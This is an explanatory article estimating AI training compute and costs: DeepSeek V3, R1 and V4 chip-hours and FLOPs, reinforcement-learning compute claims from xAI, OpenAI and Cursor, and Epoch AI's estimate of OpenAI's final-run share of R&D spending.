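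All of this work started from V3-Base, the model produced by V3's pretraining. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* both state that the $294,000 excludes the cost of V3. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compares the $294,000 with Amodei's forecast that a new model could one day cost more than $100 billion. But the $294,000 covers only the last 5% of the chip-hours used to make R1, while the forecast is for the entire cost of a hypothetical model.

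The published stages add up as follows:

| Stage | H800-hours | At $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3, from pretraining to post-training | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The table includes V3's post-training because DeepSeek used the finished V3 to judge answers and to write some of R1's training data.

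A buyer who wanted to reproduce V3 and R1 without knowing the recipe would also have to pay for experiments. DeepSeek mentions preparing for R1 with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, but gives no chip-hours for that work. Cottier and colleagues' range for whole projects, 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, would put the total very roughly at $7–23 million.

Staff pay would add to these costs. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek has about 150 employees. If the average employee cost $100,000 a year, which is a guess and may well be low, one year's pay would be $15 million, well over twice the GPU rent for training both models.

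For a team that wants to add reasoning to V3, $294,000 may be closer to the actual cost, because DeepSeek lets anyone download the model and the team doesn't need to repeat the pretraining. The team would still need 512 suitable chips and a method that works the first time.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's hardware spending

Four days after the sell-off, Patel and colleagues said the $6 million headline was wrong. They likened it to quoting one item from a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 NVIDIA Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the servers' capital cost at about $1.6 billion and their operating cost at $944 million. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history.

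Patel and colleagues are right that the published figure omits research, but they overstate the omissions. They describe the $6 million as the cost of pretraining alone, although it includes the two later stages. They also list ownership costs as omitted, but a fair rental price normally includes a share of what the owner spends on buying, powering and maintaining the hardware.

The $5.6 million and the $1.6 billion can both be accurate because the first covers only the final training run, while the second is capital spending, the money a company has tied up in equipment. The final-run figure is roughly what a competitor would need to spend to repeat the training once the recipe is known. In a year, 50,000 chips provide 438 million chip-hours. Training V3 and R1 used 0.7% of that total, or 1.7% of the hours from the H800s and H100s alone.

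The other 98% or more did not all go on research for V3. High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the chips, and Patel and colleagues list trading and serving customers among their uses. The servers also last for years and will train later models. TechSpot reported the $1.6 billion as a claim about the "true costs" behind the model, which overstates V3's cost, the opposite of the January mistake. Outsiders can't calculate what V3 cost to develop without knowing how many of the chip-hours went into experiments for it, and neither side has published that. At the companies that have disclosed enough to tell, final training runs take a minority of research and development spending, so a total several times larger than $5.6 million would not be surprising.

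Later evidence went against one of SemiAnalysis's arguments. Patel and colleagues suggested that the R1 paper omitted compute figures because they would reveal more GPUs than DeepSeek had implied. The figures later showed that R1 needed a quarter as many chips as V3, for less than two weeks in total. Failed attempts could still have used much more compute.

### Active parameters and the FLOP count

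V3 has 671 billion parameters. Some articles give 685 billion, which includes an extra module that predicts one more token ahead during training. Most of the parameters belong to experts, which are parallel blocks inside a layer. A typical layer has 256 of them, plus one that every token uses. For each token, the model selects 8 of the 256, and the other 248 do no arithmetic for that token in either the forward or the backward pass. In total, 37 billion parameters are active for each token.

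The parameter formula then gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOPs, more than Llama 3.1 405B needed. This is impossible, because the chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOPs in 2.664 million chip-hours at 16-bit peak speed. The result would imply utilisation of more than 600%.

Inactive parameters still take up memory, and spreading them over many chips means sending tokens back and forth across the network. They can therefore increase a run's chip-hours without adding FLOPs. In V3, communication between servers would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's engineers ran the two at the same time, which required reserving up to 20 of each chip's processing units for communication.

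The effort succeeded, since V3 got about as much arithmetic from each chip-hour as Llama 3.1 did. Dividing each model's pretraining FLOPs by its published chip-hours gives about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPs per chip-hour. V3 was cheaper than Llama 3.1 because it needed less than a tenth of the arithmetic, and hardly any of the saving came from more useful work per chip-hour.

### Choosing the peak speed

V3's utilisation depends on which of the chip's peak speeds goes into the calculation, and that depends on the number format.

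BF16, the usual floating-point format for training, uses 16 bits per number. FP8 formats use 8, so they can represent far fewer values, but each number takes half the memory, and the chip can multiply twice as many numbers per second. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16 bits and 1,979 trillion in 8. The H800 differs mainly in its slower connections to other chips.

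Training V3 takes the same 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs in 16-bit or 8-bit format. That is 35% of what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak and 17% of what they could have done at their 8-bit peak.

NVIDIA's advertised peaks can also mislead. They assume sparsity, so 1,979 trillion operations per second is both the listed 16-bit peak and the 8-bit peak without sparsity. V3's utilisation would be less than 9% if measured against the listed 8-bit peak of 3,958 trillion. Writers also call mixture-of-experts models like V3 "sparse", because each token skips most of the experts. That is unrelated to the chip's sparsity feature, which needs zeros in a regular pattern inside a matrix. The experts that a token uses are ordinary full matrices.

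DeepSeek calculates MFU against the 16-bit peak. Zhao and colleagues give an MFU of 38.9%, higher than the 35% from the parameter formula because they include the FLOPs used for attention. They count 250 billion FLOPs per token for V3, compared with 222 billion from the formula. Multiplying 250 billion by 14.8 trillion tokens gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is 39% of the 16-bit maximum and matches their figure.

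The paper also reports 43.7% utilisation for the same run. A language model predicts each token only from the ones before it, so about half of the possible comparisons between tokens are unnecessary. The 43.7% figure counts these comparisons, following the convention of an older training program, and the lower figure leaves them out.

| FLOPs counted | Against the 16-bit peak | Against the 8-bit peak |
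| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter formula only | 35% | 17% |
| With the attention the model needs | 39% | 19% |
| With all possible comparisons | 44% | 22% |

Neither peak fits V3 exactly, because the training mixed formats. DeepSeek ran most matrix multiplications in 8 bits but kept attention and several sensitive parts of the model in 16 or more. A stricter method compares each operation with the peak for its own format:

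shortest possible time = 8-bit FLOPs ÷ 8-bit peak + 16-bit FLOPs ÷ 16-bit peak

If the 28 billion attention FLOPs per token are counted as 16-bit and the other 222 billion as 8-bit, the shortest possible time is about 22% of the actual time. This is the fairer measure of how much of the chips' speed was used. Utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak is more useful for comparing V3 with a model trained in 16 bits, such as Llama 3.1, because it shows how much arithmetic each run got from similar hardware.

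Some of the chip's speed goes unused because keeping 8-bit training accurate takes extra work. A few unusually large values can make all the numbers that share a scale with them less precise, so DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek had the chip move its partial sums to slower, more precise circuits after every 128 elements. With these measures, the test models' prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that of the 16-bit versions. Faster arithmetic also doesn't shorten the time a chip spends waiting for data, so the doubled speed that DeepSeek mentions is theoretical.

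Anyone estimating FLOPs from chip-hours has to multiply the utilisation rate by the peak it was measured against. Applying a typical 16-bit utilisation of 40% to the 8-bit peak of V3's chips would give 7.6 × 10^24 FLOPs, more than twice the estimate from the parameter formula.

### DeepSeek's 2026 models

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. The company had based every model in between on V3's design, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, covers a large model called Pro and a small one called Flash, and gives enough detail to estimate their pretraining FLOPs:

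| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining FLOPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Pro took about three times as many FLOPs to train as V3. V4-Flash took fewer than V3, yet in DeepSeek's own tests its base model beats the base model of V3.2, a later, improved version of V3, on most benchmarks.

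DeepSeek has been less open about V4's hardware. It gave V3's chip-hours in the abstract and the dollar cost in the introduction. The V4 report's abstract and introduction give neither figure, and its description of the pretraining set-up includes token counts and batch sizes but not chip-hours. If V4-Pro's training did as much arithmetic per chip-hour as V3's, it would have taken about 7.9 million H800-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek may have used other chips at other prices, so this estimate indicates only the rough scale.

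The FLOP estimates for V4 are also less certain than those for V3. V4's training included texts of up to a million tokens. At that length, attention can require more arithmetic than the rest of the model, but V4's new attention design avoids much of it. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOPs as V3.2 to generate a token at that length. The estimate is in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which presumably count a 16-bit operation as more than one 8-bit operation, so the percentage isn't a simple ratio of the number of operations.

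A model can store its parameters in one format and calculate in another. In V4's post-training, DeepSeek rounded the experts' parameters to 4 bits, then converted them back to 8 bits for the arithmetic, so the 8-bit peak is still the relevant one for those calculations. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, multiplying 4-bit numbers directly by 8-bit ones is no faster on existing chips, although it could be on future hardware.

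V4-Pro's post-training was also much more extensive than V3's, which took 5,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The final model then wrote its own answers and learned to match the predictions that more than ten of these specialists made for the same text. DeepSeek describes the method in detail but doesn't say how much compute it took, so 9.7 × 10^24 FLOPs is best read as a minimum for V4-Pro's final training run.

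## Grok 4, o3 and Composer: comparing reinforcement learning with pretraining

DeepSeek used about 4% as many chip-hours for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning (RL) as for V3's pretraining. Six months after R1's release, Elon Musk's xAI announced RL on the same scale as pretraining. In 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said that its post-training had used more compute than the pretraining before it. OpenAI's RL compute reportedly grew more than tenfold between two of its models. The claims about xAI, Cursor and OpenAI don't include an amount or a unit. The missing unit is a bigger problem for RL than for pretraining, because RL usually takes much more chip time per FLOP.

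### What the companies disclosed

xAI released the language model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), describes RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, the company's cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". xAI gave no FLOPs, chip-hours or dollars. The size of the cluster doesn't settle the amount, since xAI didn't say how long the run lasted or how many of the chips it used.

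Accounts of the launch disagree about the baseline. The Information took it to be the RL compute used for Grok 3. R&D World reported that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba said the company had used ten times as much RL compute as was used for any rival model. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, applied the increase to training as a whole.

A slide from the launch livestream helps to choose between these readings. It showed equal pretraining compute for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and about as much RL as pretraining for Grok 4. If each model's pretraining was 10 units, Grok 4's RL was also about 10, and Grok 3's, at a tenth of that, was about 1. Total training rose from about 11 units to 20, which is less than double, so the tenfold increase can only apply to RL.

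Musk's figure at the launch has the same problem. According to R&D World, he said that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, making "100 times more training than Grok 2". If the first increase was in pretraining, Grok 4 took about 20 times as much compute as Grok 2. The figure of 100 seems to come from multiplying an increase in pretraining by an increase in RL.

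xAI also reported that better infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times as compute-efficient. The natural reading is that the tenfold increase counts actual computation and the efficiency gain comes on top. If xAI had included the gain in the tenfold figure, hardware use would have risen by a factor of only about 1.7.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, cite OpenAI's announcement of o3 as showing that RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3. The amount used for o1 is secret, and Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI released no details of how it trained the o1 models. In June 2025, after o3's release, Patel and AJ wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that AI companies were generally still spending little on RL compared with pretraining. If that was true of OpenAI, o1 must have used very little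 RL compute.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* says the company scaled RL for its coding model "20x further on the same pretrained model" as Composer 1, and that the compute used in post-training "even surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model". If nearly all of that post-training compute went to RL, Composer 1's RL had already used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining.

Cursor didn't name the base model, and Willison found that one of its researchers avoided the question when people asked what Composer 1 was built on. Without knowing the base model, we can't tell how much compute reinforcement learning would need to exceed pretraining. It would take more than 1.1 × 10^24 FLOPs if the base model's pretraining matched that of the larger Olmo 3 model, and more than 3.8 × 10^25, about 35 times as much, if it matched that of Llama 3.1 405B.

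| Statement | Baseline | Unit | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4: over ten times more compute | "Previously", probably Grok 3's RL | None | None |
| Grok 4: RL at pretraining scale | Probably its own pretraining | None | None |
| o3: over ten times more RL compute | o1 | None | None |
| Composer 1.5: 20 times more RL | Composer 1 | None | None |
| Composer 1.5: post-training exceeds pretraining | Unnamed base model | None | None |

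Cursor disclosed more about Composer 2 than about the previous version. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model as Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters and comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Composer 2.5 has the same base, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own post-training and RL made up 85% of that model's total compute.

When a developer names the base model, readers can convert a percentage of compute into a rough number of FLOPs. If Moonshot trained the base on 30 trillion tokens, a guess close to the figure for DeepSeek-V4, pretraining would take 5.8 × 10^24 FLOPs. If that is 15% of the total, Cursor's share, the other 85%, is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOPs. But if the 85% refers to chip time, Cursor's share could easily be less than half that many FLOPs.

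### What a tenfold increase means

How much a tenfold increase in RL adds to the whole of training depends on where it starts:

| RL before, relative to pretraining | RL after | Increase in total training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 4% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 500% | 4 times |

R1-Zero was in the second row, and Grok 3 was in the third if xAI's slide was accurate. The first few tenfold increases in RL add little to total training compute because RL starts out so small. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

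Multiples do give some information about performance. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that each tenfold increase in RL compute raised a model's score by about the same number of points, whatever the starting amount within the range they tested. The size of the gain differed between models.

The line can't go on forever, since no score can exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

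score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Near the ceiling, even a tenfold increase in compute adds little. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the budgets of most researchers, and that a straight line fits the earlier part well. In mathematics, predictions from either curve were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them, well short of a tenfold increase, and they were less reliable for coding and planning.

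### One step of reinforcement learning

RL repeats a four-part cycle, often thousands of times. First, the model generates rollouts, which are attempts at problems. In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, each step used 48 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 rollouts.

A program then scores each attempt, for example by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running tests on the code. It subtracts the average score for the problem, so an attempt counts as good only if it scored above average.

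Next, the training chips run the rollouts through the model again, forwards and backwards, and update its parameters to make good attempts more likely and bad ones less likely.

Finally, the new parameters go to the chips that generate text. This step needs hardly any arithmetic but can move a lot of data. Composer 2's base model has about a trillion parameters in total, and Cursor reduced each transfer to a few gigabytes by sending only the compressed changes.

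The FLOPs follow from the formulas for training and generation:

| Part of the step | FLOPs per active parameter, per token |
| --- | --- |
| Generating rollouts | 2 |
| Scoring with an ordinary program | 0 |
| Computing updates | 6 |
| Refreshing the model | Almost 0 |
| Total | 8 |

Some methods also run the rollouts through a reference model, a frozen copy that keeps the trained model from drifting too far. This adds another 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, bringing Shen and colleagues' count to 10. A scoring model adds about 2 FLOPs for each of its own active parameters per token it reads.

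The generating and training chips usually work at the same time, because many would stand idle if all of them had to finish one part before starting the next. In the set-up that Khatri and colleagues preferred, the generating chips keep producing text while the others train, and switch to the new parameters in the middle of a rollout. The drawback is that some of the text comes from a slightly outdated model, and training can become unstable if the delay gets too long.

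### Why generation uses chips poorly

A chip loses time fetching parameters from memory. Working on many texts at once makes up for some of that time, but each unfinished text needs its own memory to store intermediate results from its earlier tokens. Long rollouts use more of this memory, so a chip can handle fewer of them at once.

In serving tests described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the 16-bit version of Reflection's model Beam generated 211 tokens a second per GPU, at 50 tokens a second for each user. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, so this output requires about 10 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 0.4% of the chip's 16-bit peak.

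Each request in the test also had eight times as much input as output, and a model can process input tokens in parallel. If the chips processed all the input from scratch, utilisation was about 4%. A 4-bit version produced six times as many tokens per GPU, which would be 24% of the 16-bit peak. RL can also generate each text more slowly than a waiting user would accept, which lets the chips work on more texts at once. No single utilisation figure therefore applies to all generation.

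Rollouts also differ in length. In Olmo 3's RL, they averaged 14,628 tokens but could reach about 32,000. Ettinger and colleagues calculated that waiting for the longest rollout in each batch would have wasted up to 54% of the compute. Starting a new rollout whenever one finishes avoids much of this waste.

Tools also cause delays. A model learning to write software has to wait while its code runs, and Beam's system kept a place on the generating chips for each rollout during these pauses. The model also has to process each tool's output before it continues. For much of Beam's RL, the new input was larger than the text the model generated, even though the system reused more than 94% of the earlier input from a cache.

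Speculative decoding can use some of the idle arithmetic capacity. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This made Beam generate text 1.9 to 3 times as fast. A count based only on the final text would miss the operations used on drafts that the large model rejects.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model trains on every token it generates, that generation runs at 5% utilisation, and that training runs at 35%. Dividing FLOPs by utilisation gives the relative chip time:

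| | FLOPs | Utilisation | Chip time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | 2 | 5% | 40 |
| Training on the rollouts | 6 | 35% | 17 |
| RL in total | 8 | 14% | 57 |
| Pretraining with equal FLOPs | 8 | 35% | 23 |

Generation accounts for 25% of the FLOPs but 70% of the chip time. An RL phase with as many FLOPs as pretraining therefore costs about 2.5 times as much, assuming the same price per chip-hour.

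The cost of RL relative to pretraining is sensitive to utilisation during generation. With equal FLOPs, RL costs 1.6 times as much as pretraining if that utilisation is 10%, and 5.1 times as much if it is 2%.

By the same calculation, if RL and pretraining take equal chip time, RL does only 40% as many FLOPs. Cursor's claim that post-training surpassed pretraining could therefore be true when measured in chip-hours but false in FLOPs. xAI's phrase "pretraining scale" is ambiguous in the same way.

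Number formats also complicate the comparison. For the experts in Composer 2, Cursor used a 4-bit format in the forward pass to match the fast 4-bit arithmetic used for generation. It used a slower 8-bit format in the backward pass, which it could do because that pass wasn't limiting the system's speed. As with DeepSeek-V3, no single peak speed applies to the whole training step.

### What a figure for RL may leave out

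The example assumes that every rollout is useful, but many are thrown away. If the model solves a problem in all 16 attempts, or in none, every attempt has the average score, so comparing them teaches the model nothing. Khatri and colleagues dropped such problems from the update and stopped using problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time. A FLOP count based on the tokens used for training would miss the discarded text. If the system discards half the tokens it generates, generation rises to 40% of the FLOPs and 82% of the chip time.

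Testing generates more text that the model never trains on. Every 100 steps, Khatri and colleagues had the model attempt each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times, which produced 16,000 test rollouts for every 76,800 training rollouts.

Many tasks have no answer that a simple program can check, so developers use another language model as a judge. Beam's judge reviewed rollouts that had already passed automatic tests, and it could overrule the test results. It ran as a separate service, so a count of the chips used for generation and training could leave out the judge's compute.

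Safety monitoring can also increase compute use. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites an OpenAI estimate that monitoring models' reasoning adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers.

Tools and simulators mostly run on ordinary processors, so a count of GPU-hours leaves out most of their work. Cursor gave each Composer 2 task its own virtual computer and could run hundreds of thousands of them in a single cluster. This computing costs money but adds almost nothing to the model's FLOPs. It can also take a long time. Lambert shows data from a Microsoft training run in which the median software engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 7 minutes and one turn for mathematics and science.

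Preparing the tasks takes compute before RL starts. Patel and AJ describe one stage of RL for Alibaba's Qwen model that used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs. The questions had to be difficult but still within the model's abilities, and finding them generally requires running a model on many candidates. Developers may also generate synthetic examples to fine-tune the model before RL, as DeepSeek did for R1. They may count this work as data preparation, post-training or research.

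A company's own chip-hours can understate the compute used in training when an outside supplier does some of the work. Cursor had Fireworks AI run the text generation for Composer 2's RL, so counting only the chips in Cursor's training cluster would probably leave out most of the RL compute.

### Three measured cases

Three reports give the number of chips assigned to each side of RL:

| Run | Generating chips | Training chips | Generation's share |
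| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khatri and colleagues, standard set-up | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 160 | 64 | 71% |
| Beam | 8,576 | 1,920 | 82% |

All three shares are near or above the 70% in the worked example. They are shares of reserved chip time, so they include time that chips spent waiting.

The split also gives a rough idea of utilisation. If Khatri and colleagues' model trained on every token it generated, the generating chips together did a third as much arithmetic as the training chips. There were four times as many generating chips, so each did a twelfth as much as a training chip. If the training chips ran at 35% utilisation, the generating chips ran at about 3%. That figure would be higher if some rollouts were discarded, because the generating chips would have done more work for the same amount of training.

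For Olmo 3, the agreement with the example is partly a coincidence. Ettinger and colleagues report that the training chips spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. If these chips ran at 35% utilisation while working, they averaged about 9% overall. By the same reasoning as before, the generating chips then averaged about 1%, and the whole system about 3%. On this system, an RL phase with as many FLOPs as pretraining would have cost over ten times as much as pretraining.

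Ettinger and colleagues estimate that generation used about five times as much compute as training, after allowing for utilisation. Counting only the training chips' idle time would give a ratio of ten. The lower ratio would make sense if the generating chips were also idle about half the time.

Beam's RL was much larger. It ran for four weeks on up to 10,496 chips and produced more than 100 million rollouts. That is at most 7.1 million chip-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pretraining on the same type of chip. Reflection could therefore say, much as Cursor did, that RL used more compute than pretraining, if it measured compute in chip-hours.

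Whether Beam's RL took more FLOPs than its pretraining depends on the length of the rollouts. Pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. At 8 FLOPs per active parameter per token, 100 million rollouts would have to average about 180,000 tokens to match that. If they averaged 50,000 tokens, RL would have taken about 28% as many FLOPs as pretraining, despite using more than twice the chip time.

The training side of RL may also have lower utilisation than pretraining, because rollouts can be very long. When Reflection continued Beam's training on longer texts, before RL, median MFU was 13.7% with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with texts of up to 512,000. Part of the drop occurs because the MFU calculation leaves out attention, which was about 2% of the arithmetic in Beam's pretraining but is a larger share with texts this long.

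Khatri and colleagues avoided the conversion by measuring RL in GPU-hours. Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the whole study took more than 400,000. Readers can't compare these totals directly with a pretraining figure in FLOPs. The paper also uses GPU-hours when it puts R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. If RL took 2.5 times as much chip time per FLOP as pretraining, as in the worked example, the share of FLOPs was about 1.5%.

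### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

The largest developers appear to have moved most of their training compute to the later stages. Lambert reproduces an estimate by an outside firm, SemiAnalysis, in which pretraining falls from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. These broad categories probably include experiments as well as final training runs, so the estimate doesn't show that a released model gets eight times as many FLOPs from RL as from pretraining.

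Shen and colleagues used chess to study how developers should divide compute between pretraining and RL. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves. During RL, the models received one point for a completely correct puzzle solution and nothing otherwise. The researchers started RL from models with different amounts of pretraining to see which division of a fixed number of FLOPs gave the best result.

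With small budgets, nearly all the compute should go to pretraining, because RL achieves little when the model rarely finds a correct move. As the budget grows, further pretraining brings smaller gains and the best share for RL rises. For a 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32%. A formula fitted to the results gave about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model, each at the budget where that size became the best choice.

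The best division of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on the goal. RL clearly improved the chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt, but extra pretraining was often the better use of compute for improving the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

These percentages are shares of FLOPs, and the researchers point out that equal FLOPs needn't take equal time. They used a reference model, so RL took 10 FLOPs per parameter per token. With the utilisation rates from the worked example, 28% of the FLOPs would take about 46% of the chip time. A developer with a fixed dollar budget would have a reason to do less RL than the study suggests.

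The study's hardware figures also suggest low utilisation. For a 50-million-parameter model, 2,000 steps of RL took about 160 hours on H200 chips, which have the same 16-bit peak as the H100. Even if every rollout had reached the maximum length, utilisation would have been only about 1%. Models this small use large chips inefficiently in any case, so the figure is weak evidence about RL at a big developer.

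Chess is also much simpler than language. The models had a vocabulary of 81 tokens, every puzzle had one accepted solution, and a program could check each move exactly. Shen and colleagues warn against using their numbers as predictions for language models. But they repeated part of the work with a language model of 1 billion parameters trained on mathematics, and again found that longer pretraining led to better results and faster improvement in RL. That experiment used only one model size, so it gives little guidance on how to divide the budget for a model hundreds of times larger.

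## OpenAI in 2024: final training runs as a share of research and development compute

However a developer divides a final training run between pretraining and RL, the run is only part of its research and development (R&D) compute. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how large a part it was at OpenAI. The final runs of released models came to about 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. This percentage is the final-run share:

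final-run share = spending on final training runs ÷ spending on R&D compute

Epoch AI worked out the spending on R&D compute from press reports and estimated the cost of the final runs itself:

| Use of compute in 2024 | Spending | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final run of GPT-4.5 | $400 million | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Final runs of other released models | $80 million | Epoch AI's estimate |
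| All other R&D compute | $4.5 billion | Subtraction |
| Inference for customers | $1.8 billion | Press reports |
| Total | About $7 billion | Press reports, adjusted by Epoch AI |

### What the press reported

The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. Three months of the year remained, so part of each figure is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years".

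Those amounts add up to $5.8 billion. The total of $7 billion depends on Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI spread the research cost over two years, so that a $1 billion charge represented $2 billion of computing. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion of R&D compute. Epoch AI combined training and research because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them.

The two-year assumption is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) justifies it on the grounds that companies typically amortise GPUs over several years. But OpenAI rented nearly all its compute in 2024, so it may instead have spread rental costs over the years in which it expected to benefit from the research. Siegler noted in *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain* that OpenAI's projection of a profit in 2026 seemed to rely on spreading training costs this way.

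Doubling the charge also assumes that none of it was for computing done before 2024. Under a two-year schedule, the 2024 charge would be half of that year's spending on research compute plus half of the previous year's. If OpenAI had spent $500 million in 2023, the amount for 2024 would be $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion.

The final-run share changes with the schedule, but not enough to make final runs the larger part:

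| Treatment of the $1 billion | R&D compute | Final-run share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | $4 billion | 12% |
| Two years | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Four years | $7 billion | 6.9% |

Audited accounts that emerged in 2026 make the four-year version look unlikely. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* puts OpenAI's entire R&D expense in 2024 at $7.81 billion. That would normally include researchers' pay, so $7 billion of compute would leave only $0.8 billion for pay and everything else. Unless the accounts also spread compute costs over several years, R&D compute cost at most $7.81 billion, and final runs costing $480 million would be at least 6% of it.

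A New York Times article, syndicated in The Star as *Why does OpenAI need so much money?* (2024), supports the overall scale. It puts OpenAI's spending at more than $5.4 billion a year and its expected spending in 2029 at $37.5 billion. Both amounts are probably computing costs, because the article also mentions an expected sevenfold rise in computing costs by 2029, which matches the ratio between them. The $5.4 billion is close to the $5.8 billion in the investor documents.

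The inference figure is less certain. Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* reports $3.76 billion for 2024, about twice the amount Epoch AI used. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites a report of $2.4 billion for inference and hosting. Companies can classify the cost of serving free users in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's reported marketing costs for early 2025 included this cost.

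Inference isn't part of the final-run formula, so a higher inference figure changes the share only if it means that R&D compute was lower. If the total of about $7 billion is right and $3.76 billion of it was for inference, about $3 billion remains for R&D, and the final-run share rises to 16%.

### Matching spending to releases

To allow for the delay between training and release, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's 2024 spending with models the company released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. The main ones were GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo, a preview of the reasoning model o3, and GPT-4.5.

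Epoch AI thinks that GPT-4.5's training probably ran from May to September 2024, but OpenAI didn't release the model until February 2025. Counting only models released in 2024 would have missed the largest run and put the final-run share at less than 2%.

A one-quarter delay between training and release can't be right for every model. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so some of its training may have taken place in 2023, but Epoch AI counts all of it. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, just after the cut-off, so Epoch AI counts any training it received in 2024 as "other" R&D. Such errors would tend to cancel out for a company that releases many models of similar size, but a single model accounts for more than 80% of OpenAI's estimated spending on final runs.

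To avoid counting the same pretraining twice, Epoch AI included only the extra training for OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, which it presumed started from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It left out "derisking runs", the trial runs that prepare for a final run.

### Estimating the cost of GPT-4.5

Epoch AI had better evidence about GPT-4.5's hardware than about its FLOPs, so it skipped the FLOP count and multiplied the number of chips by the duration and a rental price:

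| | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The low and high estimates are 10th and 90th percentiles, so Epoch AI gave each quantity an 80% chance of falling between them. The number of chips comes partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona.

The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour. Together they give 185 million chip-hours and $392 million, close to Epoch AI's figure of $400 million. At 30–50% utilisation, those chip-hours would provide 2.0–3.3 × 10^26 FLOPs, roughly five to nine times as many as Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining used.

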